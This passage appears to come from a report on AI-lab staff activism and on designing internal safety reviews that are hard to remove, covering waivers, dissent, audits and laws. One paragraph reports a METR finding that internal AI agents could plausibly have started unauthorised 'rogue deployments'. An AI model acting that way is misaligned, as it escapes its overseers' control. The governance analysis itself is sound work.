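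A dozen employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google told the New York Times that colleagues were organising in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six said some workers were pressing top executives for a pause. That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged employees who stay to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition could become the trusted organiser that a private count needs, but no company is publicly known to have changed a policy because of it.

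Palisade Research, a non-profit, then published filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

These 12 people don't represent AI workers in general. Palisade found them through its own contacts. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Palisade acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The article compares the interviews with a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,489 people, whose median estimate was a 10%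 chance of extinction or a similarly permanent, severe loss of human power. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so that sample may be skewed too.

### What the attention changed

Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley responded by calling for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new regulatory agency. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

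Coxon may not deserve the credit for this. Altman had said in a podcast interview on 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and Amodei had already signed the July letter. Two people who attended a staff meeting in the week of the resignation told the New York Times that Altman had said OpenAI was willing to slow down if its rivals did too. Both companies were planning to list their shares within a year, and they feared that an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law.

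Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerated how much of this was a coordination problem, since each could stop on its own. Google gave up Project Maven without waiting for its rivals, though it had far less to lose.

Coxon may have made executives more willing to listen, but no public evidence links him to OpenAI's training pause later in September or its decision to hold back GPT-6.1. By late November, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt.

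| Campaign | Demand | Participation | Leverage | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract; renounce technology for war | Over 4,000 signers; about a dozen resignations | Staff with other job options; a small contract | Google let the contract end and pledged not to build weapons, then dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI to refuse two military uses | More than 360 signers by 27 February | Publicity; showing rivals' staff where others stood | No united refusal; OpenAI tightened its contract, partly under public pressure |
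| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI | Over 1,100 signers, including executives | Standing of the signers; no threat | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; no known joint slowdown |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Researchers to demand different conditions; companies to coordinate | One resignation, then public support from staff elsewhere | Publicity | Over 100 million views; no change of company policy traced to it |

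None of the 2026 campaigns involved a mass threat to resign like the one that returned Altman to OpenAI in November 2023. The signers mostly relied on publicity and on executives who already partly agreed with them. That may be enough to get a statement from a company, but probably not to make it give up billions of dollars.

### Leaving or staying

Resigning gives outsiders evidence of sincerity that a worried remark doesn't, because the person gives up a job. Critics often dismiss talk of extinction as a way of advertising how powerful a company's products are, but that charge is hard to make against Coxon, who no longer has an AI product to sell. The evidence is less clear when someone moves to a competitor, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, though his reasons may have been just as sincere.

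Leaving also makes it easier to speak out, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement. Resignation isn't always necessary, since Hubinger wrote something just as alarming as Coxon's posts while employed at Anthropic. But few employees are as senior as Hubinger, and OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October may have made others more careful.

A third reason applies mainly to people who make models more capable. Coxon's work helped advance the technology he feared, so leaving ended his part in it. But if Anthropic soon found an equally good replacement, development would barely have slowed.

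Employees who stay at a company can learn of problems, such as a skipped test, that outsiders may never hear about and so can't object to. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* measures insiders' knowledge by how far ahead of the public they are. It points out that a two-month lead becomes more valuable as AI develops faster, because more happens in those months. Insiders can also use the newest models in their research.

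Some people who stay also get a vote on company decisions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in the week Coxon resigned, although he did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He can now make that case to the other directors before they make decisions. For most employees, the case for staying rests instead on practical work. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risks.

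Departures can also weaken the position of the people who remain. Suppose eight members of a 20-person team are worried about safety, and four of them quit. If the team replaces them from a pool of recruits in which one in five is worried, it will end up with about five worried members. Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave, so the organisation loses the voices it most needs. In Granovetter's example, losing the person with a threshold of 1 would stop the next protest, unless colleagues treated her departure as its first act.

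A large salary gives employees a reason to believe they can do more good by staying. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in Palisade's interview series, left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. An employee can guard against self-deception by writing down in advance what would make her resign, such as three overruled safety findings in a year, and giving the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

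*Should you work at a frontier AI company*, advice from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in May 2024, concludes that "it's complicated" and depends on the role, the company and the person. That seems right, because someone who can delay a release gives up much more influence by leaving than a pretraining researcher whom the company can replace within a month. The researcher can resign publicly only once, but doing so may be the most influential thing she ever does there.

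### Nobody elected the staff

Employees who change a company's policy make decisions for people who never elected them. The Defense Department's supporters argued in 2026 that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses lawful technology. If that argument holds against Anthropic's executives, it holds at least as strongly against a few hundred engineers at Google.

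Employees also have their own interests, so future mass protests may not favour caution. Employees may want their company to keep a rule that hurts its rivals more than it hurts the company, or to protect the value of their shares, which was at stake when OpenAI's staff defeated the board in November 2023.

Executives and investors are unelected too, so keeping employees quiet would not make a company's decisions more democratic. Employees who reveal that a company has skipped a test help the public and its representatives to decide. When employees threaten to stop work unless a company adopts their preferred policy, they partly decide for everyone else, so they need a better justification. *Pacing the Frontier* largely avoids this objection because its signers asked a government to act.

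It is also unclear how many colleagues the signers speak for. About 96% of the employees in Trask's estimate had not signed the July letter, and under the threshold model, nobody can read their silence as agreement or disagreement. A company could find out by having an outsider put the same question to all staff in a secret ballot, and could publish the result whatever it was.

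## What makes a safety review hard to remove?

Google could drop its pledge against AI weapons because only management's choice had kept it in place. A safety review can be harder to remove, for example if skipping it requires the agreement of someone who gains nothing from the launch. No design will stop owners and directors who are determined to abolish a review, but a good design makes them do it openly and slowly enough for somebody to object.

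### Who has to say yes

How hard a safety review is to remove depends heavily on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Until 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was too thin. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. A busier or less stubborn reviewer could have let it through by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress changed the default so that companies had to wait for the FDA's approval.

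An AI company can set the same default by technically blocking a model's release until a named reviewer has signed off. Managers can get round this by calling a release a "preview" or a "minor update". They can also ask for a rule, similar to the old drug law, that silence counts as approval after ten days.

If one person can both launch a product and excuse it from review, the review is optional for that person. Lawrence Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times before the Challenger disaster. If different people hold these two powers, the person who wants to launch has to convince somebody else. But the split achieves little if both people's pay depends on the same boss, and that boss wants to launch.

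The reviewer therefore needs a reporting line outside the product team. The best evidence for this comes from banks. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks performed better in the 2007–08 crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored American banks on how strong and independent their risk managers were, and found that banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it.

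Banks that are already cautious may be more willing to give their risk officers high status, so the reporting line may not be what makes them cautious. A new reporting line can also exist only on paper, as it did for the Boeing engineers who still reported to their old supervisors.

### Waivers, dissent and the route to the board

A safety review waiver with no end date gradually becomes the rule. Anyone who wants the review back has to persuade busy managers to reopen a settled question. If the waiver expires after 30 days, the product team instead has to persuade them to renew it.

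Teams can get around a waiver's expiry date by renewing the waiver out of habit, so each renewal should need approval from someone more senior than the previous approver. A harder problem is that the organisation may depend on the product by the time the waiver expires, and then nobody will be willing to switch the product off.

Recorded dissent keeps an objector's own words attached to the decision. A written objection is harder to lose than a spoken one, and managers can't soften it as they pass it up. Before the Challenger launch, spoken objections never reached NASA's top managers. A recorded objection may still fail to change the decision, as when NASA's administrator overruled two in 2006.

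Frightened staff may leave the form blank, while others may object to everything to protect themselves. Company lawyers may discourage written objections, because a court could read them after an accident. Appointing a devil's advocate is probably a poor substitute. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

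The dissent also has to reach someone with authority over the person who overruled it, usually the board. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for safety concerns. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, but an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. California's SB 53 has a similar rule.

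Managers can still bury a warning in 300 pages of board papers. Directors may also lack the time or knowledge to question what they read. If they do decide to act, they may not have enough support, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023.

### Staff, money and public notice

A company can keep a review in its official policy after moving the reviewers to other work. Protected staffing guards against this by reserving a minimum number of people, or an amount of time and computing power, that the product side can't take. The promise has to be more precise than OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team. A better pledge would state an amount for each quarter and let the head of the safety team use it without asking for approval. Managers could still leave posts vacant, fill them with beginners, or reassign the reviewers for months by citing an emergency.

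Public notice lets outsiders see when the rules change. Under the Illinois act, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can publish these after making the change, when it is too late for anyone to argue against it. Thirty days' advance notice would give employees and outsiders a chance to object, and a company could exempt changes that only make the rules stricter, so that urgent fixes needn't wait.

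Giving notice of a change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its pledge to pause, but still dropped it. A company can also stop following a written rule without changing the text, in which case it has no change to announce.

### An insurer with a launch date

A hypothetical insurer with 400 employees has bought an AI agent to read home-insurance claims and pay or refuse the smaller ones. The launch is set for 1 March. The company's review takes six weeks, during which staff run the agent on old claims whose correct outcome they know. The vendor delivers the agent late, leaving two weeks before the launch.

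The agent would save $50,000 a week in handling costs, so waiting four more weeks for the review would cost $200,000. New agents of this kind have a 30% chance of a serious fault, and this one has one. It refuses valid claims that include handwritten repair invoices, about 50 of the 1,000 claims it handles each week. Each wrong refusal costs $1,500 to put right, so the total is $900,000 if nobody spots the fault for 12 weeks.

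In one design, the head of product can waive the review. He gets a bonus for launching on time, and he knows that the agent will probably work. His budget would cover the cost of a delay, but customer service would pay for handling any complaints. He writes "pilot, review to follow" and launches. An analyst has noticed that the vendor never tested handwritten invoices, but her manager sees no point in raising it now that the waiver is signed. The review never happens, because the reviewers have moved on to the next product. The problem is discovered in late May, when someone in customer service works out what the complaints have in common.

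In the other design, the agent can't go live without the approval of a risk officer whose pay the board sets. Only she can grant a waiver, for 30 days at most, and the board sees any dissent. The head of product has to explain to her why the launch can't wait. She could say no, but she lets the agent take one claim in ten if the review continues and a claims handler checks every refusal before it goes out. The analyst writes a paragraph about the invoices, and it goes to the board with the waiver.

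In the first two weeks, the handler catches about ten wrong refusals. The vendor fixes the fault, and the review ends on 29 March, two days before the waiver runs out. The insurer has lost $180,000 in savings and spent $10,000 on the extra checks.

| | Product head may waive | Officer grants a 30-day waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 1 March | 29 March |
| Cost if the agent has the fault | $900,000 | $190,000 |
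| Cost if it doesn't | Nothing | $190,000 |
| Average cost at a 30% chance of a fault | $270,000 | $190,000 |
| Customers wrongly refused because of the fault | About 600 | None, if the handler catches them all |
| What the board knows in March | Nothing | The waiver, its conditions and the analyst's objection |

If the chance of a fault were below about 21%, the stricter design would cost the insurer more on average than letting the product head waive the review. That calculation leaves out the harm to customers, some of whom would spend weeks with a hole in the roof and no money to repair it.

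The head of product can still get round the risk officer. He could call the agent "decision support" and have handlers click "accept" on whatever it suggests, or ask the vendor to add the feature in a routine update. He could also lay off half the claims handlers in March, so that the company can't manage without the agent when the waiver expires. In a firm this small, the officer probably has lunch with the people she reviews. She may also have no deputy, so if she falls ill, either nothing launches or somebody invents an exception.

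### Joining the review to an older process

An insurer would probably do well to give AI review to the people who already check its financial risks. When Hadley and colleagues asked what made internal governance of AI succeed, 10 of their 17 interviewees named integration with the organisation's existing bodies or methods. Leadership support was the next most common answer, named by six, though some of those six thought it mattered most. People in finance said an algorithm review board fitted easily into their existing risk management.

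Adding an AI safety review to an existing process costs less than building a new one. It may also make the review harder to remove, because a manager who wants to skip it has to interfere with a procedure that auditors and regulators already expect. This second advantage is an inference that nobody has tested.

The existing process also has to be suited to reviewing AI. Some people have proposed using institutional review boards, the committees that check research on human subjects. None of the interviewees thought these boards were enough. The boards deal with research, they often exempt data projects, and they aren't set up to monitor a system once it is in use.

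Money was the most common problem. Thirteen interviewees described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. A few worried that governance structures and responsible AI jobs were vulnerable in an economic downturn. One said responsible AI staff were often among the first to be fired because companies judged them by measures designed for programmers.

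The boards may have made themselves easier to cut by failing to show what they achieve. Some counted reviews or approvals, but nobody could say what number would count as good. One finance board treated the absence of public failures as success. Two interviewees wanted to track the mistakes their reviews caught, which would give a board a much better way to explain its purpose to the finance director.

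Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers. One interviewee had trouble getting volunteers to contribute on time because their main jobs came first. The other three boards, including both finance boards, made membership part of certain people's jobs, which is a modest form of protected staffing.

### Three lines of defence

In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies borrow a structure that banks use. The first line is the teams that build and release AI systems, who manage the risks of their own work. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which checks the first two and reports to the board. Schuett thought this would help to close gaps between teams and give directors a source of information other than management.

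In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett proposed that internal auditors check whether the company's way of managing risk works, for example by comparing the tests in the safety framework with the tests that staff ran. The auditors wouldn't decide whether to release a model, but whistleblowers could take concerns to them. Schuett acknowledged that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practices.

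Many banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 crisis and failed anyway. In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the system had created a "wholly misplaced sense of security", partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Ellul and Yerramilli's results also suggest that what mattered was how much power the risk managers had, so an AI company that copied the structure but gave the posts to junior staff would probably gain little.

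Stix and colleagues proposed two bodies for internal deployment that would enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. They also wanted several overlapping measures, so that one could catch what another missed.

### Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's committee

At two frontier AI companies, a body above the chief executive has powers over safety. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow over time until the Trust could choose a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

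The Trust's best documented use of its power is appointing directors. It chose Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It also has a say in changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and must approve some Risk Reports. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, so they can remove this protection too, though not as easily as they could drop a policy.

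OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are addressed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserved the committee's power to halt a release and kept the committee under the non-profit. These commitments would make it hard for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly.

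Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't settle the question, because the company didn't say who decided on them. Outsiders can't tell whether a committee has never needed to use its power or has been afraid to use it. Publishing a yearly count of the releases it reviewed, delayed and blocked would help, and wouldn't reveal anything about the models.

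### Evaluators inside the company

Employees may also get help from outsiders. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator who can see unreleased models and monitoring systems, as OpenAI's four outside assessors will, could make an employee's position much safer. An employee who suspects that a colleague skipped a test doesn't need to take documents out of the building, because the evaluator can ask for the test log. But a company that promised evaluators access voluntarily can also withdraw that access.

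METR has already tried something close to this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had previously had. The report concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning AI systems running without permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR lists a further exercise, from August to October, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies have given it free use of their models, so a company can't pressure it by threatening to withhold a fee but could still threaten to withdraw its access.

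The White House accord of 29 September is weaker because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It may be most useful to employees as something to quote in meetings, as the advocates in Duran and colleagues' paper did with company policy.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

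The Illinois act, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, and explain any material departure. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including how it appoints and empowers the senior people responsible for them. This assessment could help insiders most, because a head of safety who has kept her title but lost her staff could tell the auditor, who would have a duty to look into it.

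The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, though a company may require them to read it on the premises and forbid them to copy it. Within 30 days of receiving the auditors' report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy.

The auditor and the company are not allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company still picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, suggests that this matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories,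 paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment combined three changes, so it doesn't show which one had the largest effect. But Illinois adopted none of them. An auditor there who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is safe.

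A compliance audit also doesn't show that a model is safe. A company whose framework commits it to very little can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. And the penalties are small for such companies, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and advises them to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers secret. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees had already complained that audit paperwork was useless when lawyers used privilege to hide it. The duty to publish should make the final report harder to hide, but companies have a reason to leave frank criticism out of it.

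California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. One sets up a public register of AI auditors and will bar unregistered people from doing the audits it covers, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit. Earlier drafts extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law no longer includes the extension. If it was dropped, an auditor could finish a favourable report and start working for the company within days.

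The other law has a state agency select independent verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft offered developers an incentive to take part. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Companies have less reason to volunteer without that incentive, but it would also have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

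Almost none of this legal support is available yet.

| Support for internal staff | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's risk assessments | Operating, with companies' consent |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI; OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary |
| Illinois act | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
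| California SB 813 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; the agency has until 1 January 2028 to act |
| California AB 1405 | Register due by 1 January 2029 |

The date for the Illinois act as a whole comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A federal law that overrides state laws could change any of the last three rows.

### Rigid rules, box-ticking and captured reviewers

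Rules that make a good review hard to remove also protect bad ones. If removing a test takes a board vote and 30 days' notice, staff may keep running it for years after it has stopped finding anything. One answer is to let reviewers replace a test themselves once a side-by-side trial shows the new one is at least as good, and to require a board vote only for removing a test without a replacement. Urgent repairs also need a quicker route. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a released model, the fix shouldn't wait three weeks for a full review.

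Companies may set deadlines for reviewers to avoid long delays, but a deadline may also weaken the review. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a legal deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, reviewers who are short of time tend to approve, so companies that set deadlines should at least provide enough staff to meet them.

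Box-ticking, which may have made the surgical checklist less effective in Ontario, is harder to see, because the forms look the same whether or not anyone has thought about them. More paperwork may make this worse. At one organisation in Hadley and colleagues' study, developers had to present their reports to the board in person. This became too much of a burden, so the board switched to reading the reports, which takes less time but makes skimming easier.

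Capture means that reviewers come to serve the people they are supposed to check. This can happen without a bribe, because a reviewer who works with the same product team every week starts to share its worries about the launch and may want a job there one day. Moving reviewers between teams reduces the problem, but the new reviewer knows the product less well. If a reviewer approves 200 products in a year and refuses none, she may be captured or the products may be good. The organisation could find out which by planting a few known faults in the products and checking whether she objects to them.

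Reviewers can also be too strict. If a company blames them for every accident but never for a delay, they have a strong incentive to refuse approval. To guard against this, the insurer could have its risk officer record the cost of each delay beside the danger it was meant to prevent, and show the board both.

### Which features have evidence behind them

Nobody has run a controlled test of any of these features at an AI company. The evidence comes from other industries and varies a lot.

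| Feature | Best evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line outside the product team | Banks in the 2007–08 crisis | Fairly good, but cautious banks may differ in other ways |
| Direct board access | The same bank studies | Covers risk officers who report to the board, not other staff |
| No release without approval | Thalidomide | One striking case |
| Separate authority to launch and to waive | Challenger | Shows the danger of combining them, not the effect of separating them |
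| Protected staffing | Columbia's safety staff, who relied on the shuttle programme for money | Cases only |
| Recorded dissent | NASA in 2006; experiments on groups | It informs the decision-maker but may not change the decision |
| Waivers that expire | None specific | Rests on argument |
| Public notice of changes | Anthropic's dropped pledge | It exposes a change but doesn't prevent it |

The strongest single study, the experiment in Gujarat, concerns outside auditors, not any of these eight features. Expiring waivers would be among the easiest of the eight to test. A company with 20 product teams could give ten of them waivers that expire after 30 days and leave the other ten with open-ended ones, then count how many postponed reviews each group had completed after a year.
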